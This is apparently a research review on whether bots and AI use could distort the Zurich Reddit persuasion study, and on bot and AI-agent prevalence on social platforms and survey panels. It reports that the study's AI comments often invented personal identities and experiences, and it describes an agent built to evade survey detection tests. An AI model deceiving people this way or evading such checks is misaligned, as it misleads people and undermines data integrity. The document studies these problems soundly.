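Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, objected that the study had no controls for bots. They argued that because Reddit hosts so much AI-generated content, the researchers may have tested whether language models can persuade other language models. Jaidka and Ahmed note that members of the forum raised the same doubt. Alpert and Adams did not estimate how many bots this would take, but the published rates are enough for a rough calculation.

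Suppose that people found the generic AI replies no more convincing than ordinary comments and gave them a delta 2.7% of the time, while bots gave one to every AI reply. If π is the share of original posters who are bots, the study would observe a rate of:

*π × 100% + (1 − π) × 2.7%*

This equals the observed 16.8% when π is 14.1/97.3, or about 14%. About one original poster in seven would have to be a bot for bots to account for the whole advantage of the generic replies.

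Real bots would probably accept fewer replies. When Chen and colleagues had language models play original posters, the models accepted from about a third to about 80% of replies, depending on the model. The table shows the share of bots needed to erase each style's advantage under these assumptions.

| Style of reply | Observed delta rate | Bots reward every AI reply | Bots reward 80% | Bots reward a third |
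|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 16% | 20% | 50% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 14% | 18% | 46% |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 6% | 8% | 21% |

Only 2.7% of ordinary comments earned a delta, and bots that gave deltas to everyone would have pushed that rate higher. So the bots would have had to favour the study's replies over other people's. They might have preferred prose that resembled their own, or rewarded one early, well-written reply per thread and ignored the rest.

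Random assignment also limits how much of the result bots could explain, because it should have spread any bots about evenly across the three styles of AI reply. Bots that rewarded every AI reply would have rewarded the community-aligned replies too, and only 9% of those won a delta. Even if all of those deltas came from bots, the rate among people for generic replies would be 8.6%, about three times the rate for human-written replies. This limit could be wrong, because the confidence interval for the community-aligned replies reaches 14%, and bots might have disliked that style, which was modelled on human comments. But bots could then explain the result only if there were many of them and they favoured the other styles.

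The available evidence on AI-written posts points to a smaller share. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a strict detector on long posts. It flagged at most 3.45% of those on r/ChangeMyView in any quarter, and that peak came just before the experiment. If all of those posts came from bots that rewarded every AI reply, the generic replies' success rate among people would still be 13.8%. A looser threshold doubled the estimate for Reddit as a whole, and if the figure for r/ChangeMyView also doubled, the rate would be 10.6%. The result for the community-aligned replies is less secure, because their rate would fall to 5.7% in the first case and to 2.3%, slightly below the rate for human commenters, in the second.

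A detector of AI-written text can overcount bots by flagging people who ask ChatGPT to write up their opinions but still decide for themselves whether to award a delta. It can also undercount bots by missing well-disguised ones. Logan MacGregor, one of the forum's moderators, told the podcast Community Signal that bots were "invading us daily" and that the moderators were constantly shutting them down. An original poster must answer challengers within three hours, which rules out most simple scripts but not an AI agent.

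The experiment itself shows that the lack of complaints about bot posters proves little. Thirteen of its accounts ran for months, and the researchers wrote that no user had raised concerns that AI wrote the comments. MacGregor had identified one of the accounts as a bot before becoming a moderator, but did not report it. Users could also miss bots among the posters, or notice them and not report them.

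### AI among the "human" commenters

AI among the supposedly human commenters would make the study's AI look less persuasive by comparison, as it would among the human persuaders in the quiz experiment. Suppose 10% of these commenters were AI and won deltas as often as the study's generic replies. They would contribute about 1.7 percentage points of the commenters' 2.7% success rate, and real people's success rate would be about 1.1%. The generic replies would then be about 15 times as successful as people, instead of six times.

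AI commenters this persuasive could have made up at most 16% of the total, because at that share they would account for every delta in the human figure. The actual share was probably far smaller. La Cava and colleagues examined five discussion forums, including r/ChangeMyView, and the detector never flagged more than 1.28% of long comments in a month. At that share the human rate would be 2.5%, which hardly changes the comparison. The experiment's own accounts could not have made much difference, since they posted about 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that receives about 7,000.

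Account data could have settled much of this. The researchers had the posters' usernames, and for the personalised replies they had collected up to 100 posts and comments from each poster. They used these histories to guess posters' age and politics, and could also have looked for round-the-clock activity, repeated text or accounts that Reddit later suspended. Reddit itself holds login and device records that outsiders can't see. The researchers could also have run a simple test, comparing posters who had been active since before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with posters on newer accounts. If the AI did equally well with both, bots would be an unlikely explanation for its success, although accounts can change hands. Comments from before that date would also have given a human baseline with almost no AI-written comments in it.

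### The deleted posts are a bigger problem

The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts (55%) because someone had deleted them after the AI replied. That is several times any plausible number of bots. The deletions are also unlikely to be random, since a poster who dislikes the replies may delete the thread, and moderators may remove one whose author never comes back to argue. The posters who remain are probably more engaged and more willing to award a delta. The researchers did not report whether they also dropped deleted posts from the human figure.

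The published totals show how much the deleted posts could change the results. If the groups were equal in size, the 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas, a combined rate of 14.6%. If the deleted posts produced none, the rate across all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 137 deltas for all the accounts' comments, so at most about 67 can have come from the deleted posts, which would make the overall rate 12.9%. Even 6.6% is more than twice the human rate of 2.7%. But the worst case for generic replies is 7.6%, which would make them less than three times as persuasive as humans, rather than "six times as persuasive".

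Deletion also means that fewer bots would be needed to produce the result. If the true rate for generic replies was 7.6%, only 5% of original posters would have to be bots that reward every AI reply, instead of 14%. Doubling the peak share of AI-written posts on the forum gives 6.9%, which is above that 5%. Several unlikely things would all have to be true: no deleted post produced a delta, every AI-written post came from a bot, and those bots rewarded all the AI replies but hardly any human ones. Still, deletion and bots together could erase an advantage that would survive either problem alone.

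The deletions also weaken the comparison between styles, even though the researchers randomised it. Randomisation balanced the styles across the original 1,061 posts, not the 478 left after deletions, and the researchers did not report deletions by style. Suppose that two styles of comment each result in 27 deltas from 354 posts, but one annoys more posters and leads to 204 deletions instead of 174. The more annoying style would then look more persuasive, with a success rate of 18% among the remaining posts compared with 15% for the other.

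### What the released comments can show

After the disclosure, Reddit allowed the moderators to release the AI-generated comments. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed holds 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads across five subreddits. At least 454 of these threads are not among the 1,061 posts in the published results, so dividing the archive's deltas by its comments is not a valid check of the reported rates. The archive also doesn't record which model or style produced each comment.

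The archive does show what kind of persuasion the experiment tested. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience, such as a job or a past trauma. All of these claims were false, since a language model has neither. About 75% of the comments appealed to outside sources, and 93% disagreed with or corrected the poster. In earlier studies of human arguments on the forum, most comments made no claim to authority. Some of the AI's advantage may therefore have come from invented life stories that an honest commenter could not have used. The archive can't show how much, because the researchers did not randomise whether a reply contained an invented story.

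The archive contains only the AI's side of the conversation, and researchers cannot tell from a comment's wording whether its reader was a person. But the archive does identify the threads. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest comparing the AI comments with human ones in the same threads. Both would have faced the same original poster, so a bot that rewarded everyone would favour neither side, though a bot that preferred AI prose would still favour the AI comments. Researchers could also check how old the posters' accounts are and whether Reddit has since suspended them. This would be hardest for deleted posts, because Reddit removes the username when a user deletes a post.

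## How many accounts on social platforms are bots, and how good are the estimates?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of social media accounts that are bots, and even an accurate one would not show what share of a particular study's subjects are bots. The best-known estimates for Twitter range from under 5% to 15%, partly because they count different kinds of accounts. The detectors behind many of these estimates also misclassify some people as bots and miss bots that behave like people.

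### Why one platform has several bot shares

A bot share can be a percentage of all registered accounts, of accounts active in a given month, of posts, or of accounts that respond to a particular message. These percentages can differ widely on the same platform because many registered accounts are dormant and an active bot can post far more often than a person. The relevant share for a persuasion study is the percentage of bots among the accounts whose responses are counted.

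Suppose that bots make up a share b of the active accounts, and that a bot is k times as likely as a person to end up in the study's data. The contamination share is then:

*π = (b × k) / (b × k + 1 − b)*

If 5% of active accounts are bots and bots are as likely as people to enter the data, π is also 5%. If bots are ten times as likely as people to enter, π rises to 34%, and if they are a tenth as likely, it falls to 0.5%.

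The value of k depends on what subjects have to do. A study of original posters on r/ChangeMyView includes accounts that have to argue with challengers, while a study that counts upvotes includes any account that can click a button. The topic also matters, because people who run bots to promote a product or political party will send them to discussions of it. A researcher who puts a platform's published figure into the mixture formula assumes that k equals 1.

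### The dispute over Twitter's 5%

For years Twitter told investors that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", the accounts that log in on a given day and can see advertisements. Its staff regularly reviewed random samples of these accounts, using private information such as IP addresses and phone numbers. The 5% figure included spam accounts run by people and excluded automated accounts that followed the rules, such as those that post earthquake alerts, so it was not an estimate of bots.

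In 2017 Onur Varol, Emilio Ferrara and colleagues estimated from public data that 9% to 15% of active English-language accounts on Twitter were bots. They trained a model on accounts already labelled as bots or people, then used it to score others on more than a thousand features, including the timing and wording of their posts. The two ends of the range came from versions of the model trained on different mixes of simple and sophisticated bots. This estimate and Twitter's could both have been right, because Varol and colleagues counted permitted bots as well as spam and looked only at accounts that posted regularly, while Twitter's total also included the many people who log in just to read.

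The difference became a legal matter in 2022, when Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter and then tried to withdraw, accusing the company of understating how many of its accounts were false. Musk's court filing used Botometer, a public tool from the same research group, to argue that the true share was at least 10%. Twitter replied that Botometer had earlier rated Musk's account as highly likely to be a bot. Musk completed the purchase that October, before any trial, so no court ruled on the number.

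Botometer had mistaken many other people for bots. Florian Gallwitz and Michael Kreil tested it on accounts whose owners were publicly known. In April 2018, at the threshold most researchers used, it flagged nearly half of the members of the US Congress who were on Twitter, and a year later about 12% of Nobel laureates. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Jonas Kaiser found in 2020 that scores for the same accounts changed over a few months, so a person could count as a bot one week and not another. Botometer's developers retrained it several times and advised against treating a score as conclusive, but many studies had already done so.

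An error rate this high could account for much of an estimated bot share. A detector that mistakenly flags 10% of people as bots will report a bot share of 10% on a platform that has none.

### What Meta and Reddit disclose

For years, Meta estimated that fake accounts made up roughly 4% to 5% of Facebook's monthly users. This estimate is no closer to a count of bots than Twitter's was, because Meta's definition of a fake account includes personal profiles set up for a business or a pet.

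Reddit's recent announcements describe its measures against bots but don't estimate how many of its accounts are bots. According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced on 25 March 2026 that the site would label permitted automated accounts, keep removing spam and ask some accounts to verify that a human runs them. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) reports that Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day.

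This is a large number, but it counts the accounts removed each day, not those on the site at any moment. To estimate the latter, multiply daily removals by the average number of days the accounts last. If Reddit removes them after an hour on average, about 4,000 exist at once, and if it takes 30 days, 3 million do. Neither total includes bots that Reddit never catches. A newer figure also leaves out what Reddit misses. PCWPlus' *A Reddit mesterséges intelligenciával veszi fel a harcot… a mesterséges intelligencia ellen* (2026), a Hungarian news report from July, cites Reddit's statement that new systems built on language models prevent 23 million views of spam a day. To turn that into a share, a researcher would need to know how many views of spam still get through.

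Human verification might help researchers more than removal counts do, but Reddit uses it sparingly. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* quotes Huffman as saying that the prompts will come in "rare" cases and "will not apply to most users". Reddit prompts accounts that show signs of automation, and their owners can verify with a passkey or Apple's Face ID. The absence of a prompt shows only that Reddit did not flag the account. An account that passes may still be run by an AI agent, because its owner can complete the check and then hand the account back to the agent. Huffman's stated aim, as Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026) quotes it, is to "confirm there is a person behind the account", but researchers studying persuasion also need to know whether that person read the argument and wrote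 the reply.

Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that Reddit began marking the profiles of registered automated accounts with "[App]" on 31 March 2026. Researchers can use this label to exclude those accounts before a study begins, but operators of covert bots have no reason to register them.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

When researchers know how often a detector errs, they can correct the share it flags. Two rates describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of bots that it flags, and specificity is the share of people that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged accounts are then a mixture of bots caught and people flagged by mistake:

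*flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)*

Solving for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

*true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 9.25% of the accounts in a study. The true share of bots is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 5%. In a sample of 10,000 accounts, 500 would be bots, and the detector would flag 450 of them. It would also flag 475 of the 9,500 people. Just over half of the 925 flagged accounts would belong to people, because people outnumber bots 19 to 1 and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them.

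The correction works for the total but cannot identify which 475 flags are wrong. It also depends heavily on specificity when bots are rare:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | True share if 9.25% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 95% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 92% | 1.5% |
| 60% | 95% | 7.7% |

Lowering the assumed specificity by three percentage points reduces the estimate from 5% to 1.5%. At a specificity of 90%, the formula gives a negative share, so the assumed error rates cannot be right for those accounts. Botometer's error rate ranged from about 12% to nearly 50% across the groups that Gallwitz and Kreil tested, so a specificity measured on one population may be badly wrong for another.

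Researchers can measure specificity on accounts whose owners they know, as Gallwitz and Kreil did. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because known bots are usually ones that somebody has already recognised, and these may be easier to catch than the rest. Researchers can avoid this problem by running the bots themselves. The Zurich experiment was accidentally such a test. Reddit caught 21 of its 34 accounts within two weeks, a sensitivity of 62%. The experiment couldn't measure how many people Reddit banned by mistake over the same period.

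The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With the detector in the example, the confidence interval becomes about 18% wider. With one that catches only 20% of bots and has a specificity of 99%, it becomes more than five times as wide.

### AI-written text is not a count of bots

Several groups of outside researchers have looked for machine-written text instead of bot accounts. The two differ because people also post text that a chatbot wrote, and a bot can vote without writing anything. Reddit also distinguishes between them, since using AI to write posts or comments does not break Reddit's rules, according to the Slashdot article.

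La Cava and colleagues collected 38 million comments and 4 million posts made in 51 large subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) from January 2022 to December 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how closely a text's word choices match a language model's predictions. They scored only texts of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), because detectors are more accurate on long passages, and counted a text as machine-written only if the detector put the probability at 99% or more. The length rule left 9 million comments, about a quarter of the total.

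The flagged share varied widely between forums. It peaked at 8.46% of comments on r/teenagers in February 2023 and 6.33% on r/askscience that July, but never exceeded 1.28% on r/politics. An earlier study by Sun and colleagues, cited by La Cava and colleagues, ran a different kind of detector on 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and estimated that about 2.5% were AI-written. An average like this can hide large differences between forums.

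Text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a rough test for false alarms, because few people could post convincing machine text then. In most of the 51 subreddits, the flagged share first rose measurably that month, which suggests that the strict threshold rarely flagged human writing. On r/teenagers, however, the detector was already flagging comments earlier in the year. La Cava and colleagues inspected some of them, found repetitive text without punctuation, and attributed it to primitive text generators. Teenagers can also write this way, so some of these flags may have been mistakes.

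About 2% of active users produced all the flagged comments, and in the later part of the period only around a fifth of these users' comments were flagged. This looks more like people who sometimes use a chatbot than like fully automated accounts. But a fully automated account would show the same pattern if the detector caught only one in five machine-written comments. Researchers need to know the detector's sensitivity to tell the two apart.

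Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested that sensitivity on Reddit text. They had four language models write posts to match 300 real ones from before ChatGPT, and replies to those posts. They measured how well Fast-DetectGPT ranked machine text above human text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored between 0.88 and 0.97 on posts. On replies, it scored 0.79 for GPT-4o and only 0.55 to 0.66 for the other three models. A second detector, Binoculars, did better on replies, scoring 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 0.70 for GLM-5.2, the newest of the four. Both detectors would probably do worse on text edited to avoid detection.

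Their main analysis compares average detector scores instead of labelling individual texts. They averaged the scores for 274,411 posts and 223,775 comments, then compared the change from 2021–22 to 2024–25 in advice forums, such as r/legaladvice, with the change in hobby forums, such as r/knitting. If the detector misclassifies the same kind of human writing as AI in both periods, that error cancels out. The average score for posts rose by 0.053 points more in the advice forums than in the hobby forums. Since the models' posts scored 1.56 to 2.48 points above human ones, this corresponds to an extra 2 to 3 percentage points in the share of posts written by AI.

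That is the difference between two kinds of forum, so it doesn't give the share of Reddit posts written by AI. If AI had come to write 20% of the posts in both, the method would have returned zero. The comments showed no extra rise. With GPT-4o as the reference, Binoculars gave a change of −0.5 points (95% interval −3.0 to 2.2). But neither detector could reliably recognise comments by the two least detectable models, so text from models like those could have increased undetected.

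AI-written posts that the detector missed could matter for r/ChangeMyView, where the flagged share of long posts peaked at 3.45%. If the detector wrongly flags one human post in a thousand and catches half of the AI-written posts, the corrected share is 6.7%. If it catches only a quarter, the share is 13.5%, close to the 14% share of bots that could explain the whole advantage of the Zurich experiment's generic replies. The detector ranked posts well in tests by Ibrahim and Zaki, which makes a catch rate of a quarter less likely, although they did not test it at the strict threshold. The habits of users who posted flagged text also suggest that many of the AI-written posts may come from people.

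The figures for comments are less reliable. If a detector had the same false-alarm rate but caught only a tenth of machine-written comments, the 1.28% peak on r/politics would mean that about 12% of comments were machine-written. La Cava and colleagues scored longer comments than Ibrahim and Zaki did, which should help, but nobody has measured how much.

### A consultation with three bots to every person

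Bots can be rare across a platform on average and still be very common in one place. The UK government held a public consultation on smoking and youth vaping from 12 October to 6 December 2023 and received 118,756 responses. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that officials classified 90,835 of them (76%) as the work of bots and analysed the other 27,921.

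Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath later obtained more detail through a freedom of information request. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) explains that almost all the flagged responses concerned one proposal, to restrict the sale of disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports from Maani and Gilmore's paper that all but two of the flagged responses answered just three questions, over 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions, and none of the flagged responses contained written comments.

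When every response was counted, 81.3% of respondents appeared to oppose restrictions, but 79.6% supported them once the flagged responses were removed. The mixture formula reproduces the first figure, because the flagged responses, 76.5% of the total, were almost unanimously opposed, as were about a fifth of the rest. The consultation also asked about raising the age of sale for tobacco, but few of the flagged responses addressed that question. The contamination share could therefore be about three quarters for one question and close to zero for another in the same survey.

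If 76.5% of the subjects in a randomised experiment were bots that did not respond to the treatment, a 3-point effect on people would be measured as 0.7 points, and the study would need about 18 times as many subjects to detect it as one without bots.

Nobody outside the government has been able to check whether the responses were flagged correctly. Officials said the fraudulent responses did not fit the path a person takes through the online form, and that many were duplicates sent in quick succession from a small number of IP addresses. They did not publish their detection method. According to Bot Mutiny, the health department gave Maani and Gilmore only the content of the responses and refused them the metadata that would have let them test the classification.

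The published description makes automation very likely, but some of the submissions may still have been made on behalf of real people. A campaign website that filled in the form for each supporter who clicked a button could leave similar traces. Maani and Gilmore cite an earlier British consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. They conclude that the evidence does not identify who sent the vaping responses or why.

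The Guardian attributed the responses to AI, but Maani and Gilmore do not say what software produced them, and a simple script could have ticked the same boxes thousands of times. Such a script is easy to catch, but a bot that completed the form in the normal order, varied its answers and used many IP addresses could have passed the officials' test. Its responses would then be among the 27,921 that the officials treated as genuine.

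## How many paid survey participants are AI agents or let AI answer?

AI agents appear to make up 1% or less of respondents on most survey panels, and frequent ChatGPT users on Prolific let it supply answers in about 1% of the studies they take. Both figures are averages, and some rates are much higher. About a third of Prolific workers used AI on a task that required a lot of writing, and researchers have flagged anywhere from 11% to 84% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) as software or users of AI.

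### Why panels attract fraud

Panels pay per completed survey, so members who can finish surveys without reading them earn more per hour. The payments are small, such as the $1.25 that Xu and Malkin (2026) paid for a five-minute questionnaire in *A Penny for Your Prompts*. But software can run continuously, and one operator can run many copies of it. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* raises the possibility that completing surveys with agents could become a business.

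An AI agent that evades detection can cost more to run than it earns from surveys. For *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) had an expert who knew all their detection tests build an agent to evade them. The agent passed every test it attempted, but it took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that people finished in about 8, and it cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Its running costs would have to fall by 84% to break even. Simpler agents failed the tests, but they may be good enough for the many surveys without such tests.

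A survey that anyone can open has even less protection than a panel. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a questionnaire that researchers shared through social media and professional groups in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They received 32 in the first three weeks, but the total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

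Some survey companies recruit and pay their own members, while marketplaces resell access to respondents from many suppliers. A researcher who uses a marketplace may not know who recruited a given respondent, which makes panel fraud harder to trace. Gordon and colleagues compared direct panels, marketplaces and hybrids of the two, and found that direct panels had the best human data and marketplaces the worst. Direct panels charged more per response but cost the least per response of acceptable quality.

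Survey companies can themselves commit panel fraud, with or without AI. In April 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, announced charges against people connected with two American survey companies, Op4G and Slice (*Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million*). According to the indictment, senior managers at Op4G decided in 2014 to raise revenue by fabricating data. They and their associates allegedly paid people they called "ants" a small fee to pose as genuine survey takers. The ants received instructions on how to answer the screening questions, how long to stay on each survey and how to hide their location. Three men have since pleaded guilty, according to the same office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (2026).

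The companies often mixed the ants' answers with real ones, which they called "scrambling the eggs", according to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026). Customers therefore could not tell how much of their data was false. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had hired Op4G for a study of mindfulness and was about to publish when he learned of the charges. An FBI agent told him that not all of the company's data was fake, but that nobody could say how much of his was. He collected all his data again, and the numbers changed slightly but his main findings held. A 2023 study of social media and young adults with cancer was retracted because its researchers had lost confidence in its conclusions, although they could not prove that their data was false.

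The ants were bogus respondents, but they were people, and researchers have sometimes blamed software for bad answers from people like them. In 2022, Webb and Tangney concluded that fewer than 3% of the questionnaire responses in their sample came from humans. The Association for Psychological Science reports that later papers disputed this and attributed most of the poor answers to people.

### What ChatGPT histories show

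Most estimates of AI use in surveys rely on workers' own reports or on AI detectors. Sehgal and colleagues instead matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers with their Prolific records. These workers all used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their histories to an earlier project. Between December 2022 and February 2026, they made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies, or about 1,750 submissions each.

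The researchers found 12,564 submissions in which the worker had sent ChatGPT a message between starting and finishing the study. A language model read these exchanges and judged that ChatGPT had answered a question for the worker, or materially contributed to an answer, in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). A human annotator who checked 100 of the 12,564 submissions agreed with the model on 88. Errors by the model can't have hidden much AI use, because the share would have been only 1.8% even if ChatGPT had supplied an answer in all 12,564.

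Although 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, 21 workers (5%) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Without those 21, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%. A study of 1,000 people recruited from this group would contain about ten assisted submissions on average, and more if it attracted the heavy users.

Researchers had little chance of spotting these workers from their approval records. The researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, against 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases the chats showed that the study had explicitly banned AI, and the researchers paid for all 60. Many studies admit only workers with a high approval rate, which a worker who regularly uses ChatGPT can easily keep.

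Workers used ChatGPT to help with closed questions, such as choices and ratings, in about 53% of the assisted submissions, and with attitudes, preferences or other personal judgements in 55%. Persuasion experiments usually measure their outcomes with questions like these. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* explains that the company's check for chatbot text covers only free-text answers, so it would miss a rating that a worker had copied from ChatGPT.

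The 1% could be too high or too low for Prolific as a whole. Sehgal and colleagues chose weekly ChatGPT users, who made up 63% of respondents in their follow-up survey of Prolific workers. If the remaining 37% never used ChatGPT for studies and took as many studies as the others, the platform's rate would be about 0.6%. But 76.5% of the 408 also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the researchers had no records from those services. If participants got three times as much help from other chatbots as from ChatGPT, the platform's rate would be about 2.5%.

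All the workers were volunteers, and heavy cheaters may have declined to take part. Of the 767 people who had donated chat histories, 425 later shared their Prolific records. Those who refused used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, and everyone had donated their chats before the researchers asked for the records, so nobody had an obvious reason to delete incriminating chats. But the 767 were only about a quarter of the people who had qualified for the earlier project, and someone who runs an AI agent on several accounts would be unlikely to hand over the evidence. The study covers only Prolific, one of the better panels, and not marketplaces.

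AI assistance was more common in studies that took longer and paid more. An experiment in which people debate a chatbot for several minutes may therefore have a higher rate than a short questionnaire. The rate showed no sign of rising over the three years, although ChatGPT became far more capable in that time.

### AI agents on different panels

Chat histories reveal people who consult a chatbot, but not agents that run on other software. To look for agents directly, Gordon and colleagues recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 samples from ten platforms and ran an automated check for signs that software was operating the browser. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on any other platform.

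Even the flagged respondents on MTurk were probably not language models; their answers looked more like the work of scripted bots. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. Three AI chatbots that the researchers gave the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure.

Prolific funded this study and built the detector. Two of the paper's authors work there, including lead author Andrew Gordon, and a third used to advise the company. Sean Westwood, whose AI respondent guessed the hypotheses of political science experiments, told Retraction Watch he had declined an invitation to collaborate. He pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said outsiders could not verify the results without access to the detector. Customers can now use the detector in their own studies, but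 Prolific keeps some details of how it works secret so fraudsters can't evade it.

In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys that five AI agents had completed and passed all 124 that people had completed. False alarms must also be rare in practice, since the detector flagged almost nobody outside MTurk. The trial can't show how many agents of other designs the detector would miss, and a low flagged share could also mean that it missed them.

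Prolific promises customers double their money back for AI agents, but this does not help to show how common agents are. The company pays only for submissions that its own check rates as "low authenticity" and accepts no other evidence, so it pays nothing for agents that the check misses.

Zhang and colleagues, who all work at universities, ran a separate comparison of seven platforms. They chose five tests that people rarely failed but commercial AI agents usually failed. To measure false alarms, they gave the survey to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed at least one test. The last column of the table shows their results after correction for the detector's mistakes, assuming that the tests catch every AI respondent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people.

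| Platform | Respondents | Failed typing test | Failed any of five tests | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 39.5% |

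These figures are much higher than those from Gordon and colleagues, but the two studies counted different things. The typing test flags text that appears too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes, so it can flag a person who pastes an answer from ChatGPT, whom a check for automated browsers would not flag. People at home can also look things up or paste from their notes, which the 211 people sitting with a research assistant were less likely to do. The false-alarm rate online is therefore probably above 2.4%, and the corrected shares are too high if read as shares of AI agents.

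The samples are also small. Prolific's 6.0% is 12 people out of 200, and the difference from the in-person group is not statistically significant. The ranking is more reliable at the extremes, since MTurk did far worse than every other platform. Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers at the end of July 2026.

The choice of panel could matter a great deal for a persuasion experiment. Suppose the true effect on people is 3 points. If 1% of respondents were bots that ignored the treatment, the study would measure 2.97 points. If 17.6% were suspect, as in the table's figure for the Qualtrics panel, it would measure 2.5 points if those respondents ignored the treatment and 6.7 points if they moved by 24 points.

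### Why estimates range from 0% to 35%

Sehgal and colleagues note that published estimates of AI assistance run from 0% to 35%. Much of this range comes from differences in the tasks. The highest figure comes from *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 161 Prolific workers were asked to summarise scientific abstracts. The researchers chose this task because it is laborious for people and easy for a language model. Using a program trained to recognise AI-written summaries, they estimated the rate of AI assistance at 33% to 35%, depending on how they corrected for the program's errors. This is a fair estimate for summaries, but workers have much less reason to use a chatbot when answering an attitude survey.

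A task's instructions and format also affect how many workers use AI. In a second experiment with 720 workers, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 28% used AI to summarise an abstract when nothing discouraged them. The estimate fell to 16% when the instructions directly asked workers not to use AI and the abstract appeared as an image they could not copy. A gentler request to summarise "in your own words" had almost no effect.

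The 0% comes from Xu and Malkin, who recruited 50 Prolific workers for each of three versions of a survey about drones. They flagged anyone who copied the survey's text and pasted in a long passage from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. They flagged four people in the basic version (8%), one in a version twice as long, and nobody in a version that asked participants not to use AI. With only 50 people per group, the difference between four and none could easily be chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that asking participants not to use AI eliminates the problem. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) took steps to deter AI use and still found that about 9% of 928 Prolific participants had submitted text they could not have typed.

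The same drone survey produced a very different result on MTurk, where Xu and Malkin flagged 83.7% of 49 participants, all of whom had approval rates above 98%. About 41% of the MTurk sample had IP addresses closely related to those of other participants, compared with none of the Prolific sample, so some of these accounts may have belonged to the same operation. Xu and Malkin found no agents operating a browser, but they collected their data in July and August 2025, before such agents were widely available.

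Workers do not reliably report whether they used AI. All 150 Prolific participants in the drone survey said they had not, including the five Xu and Malkin had flagged. In the second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, 31 workers left strong evidence of AI use, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 admitted it. On MTurk, 39% of drone-survey participants said they had used AI, but some may have been clicking at random.

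Questions about AI use can also cover very different periods. Sehgal and colleagues asked 504 Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help with a study, and 11% said yes. They asked another 1,996 workers only how many statements on a list were true, so that nobody had to admit to using AI directly. Only some lists included the statement about AI, and the difference in average counts between lists with and without it gave an estimate of 14%, not significantly more than direct questioning. Neither figure is comparable with the 1% of submissions, because a worker who used ChatGPT in one study out of 1,000 counts fully as a user in these surveys but adds almost nothing to the share of submissions.

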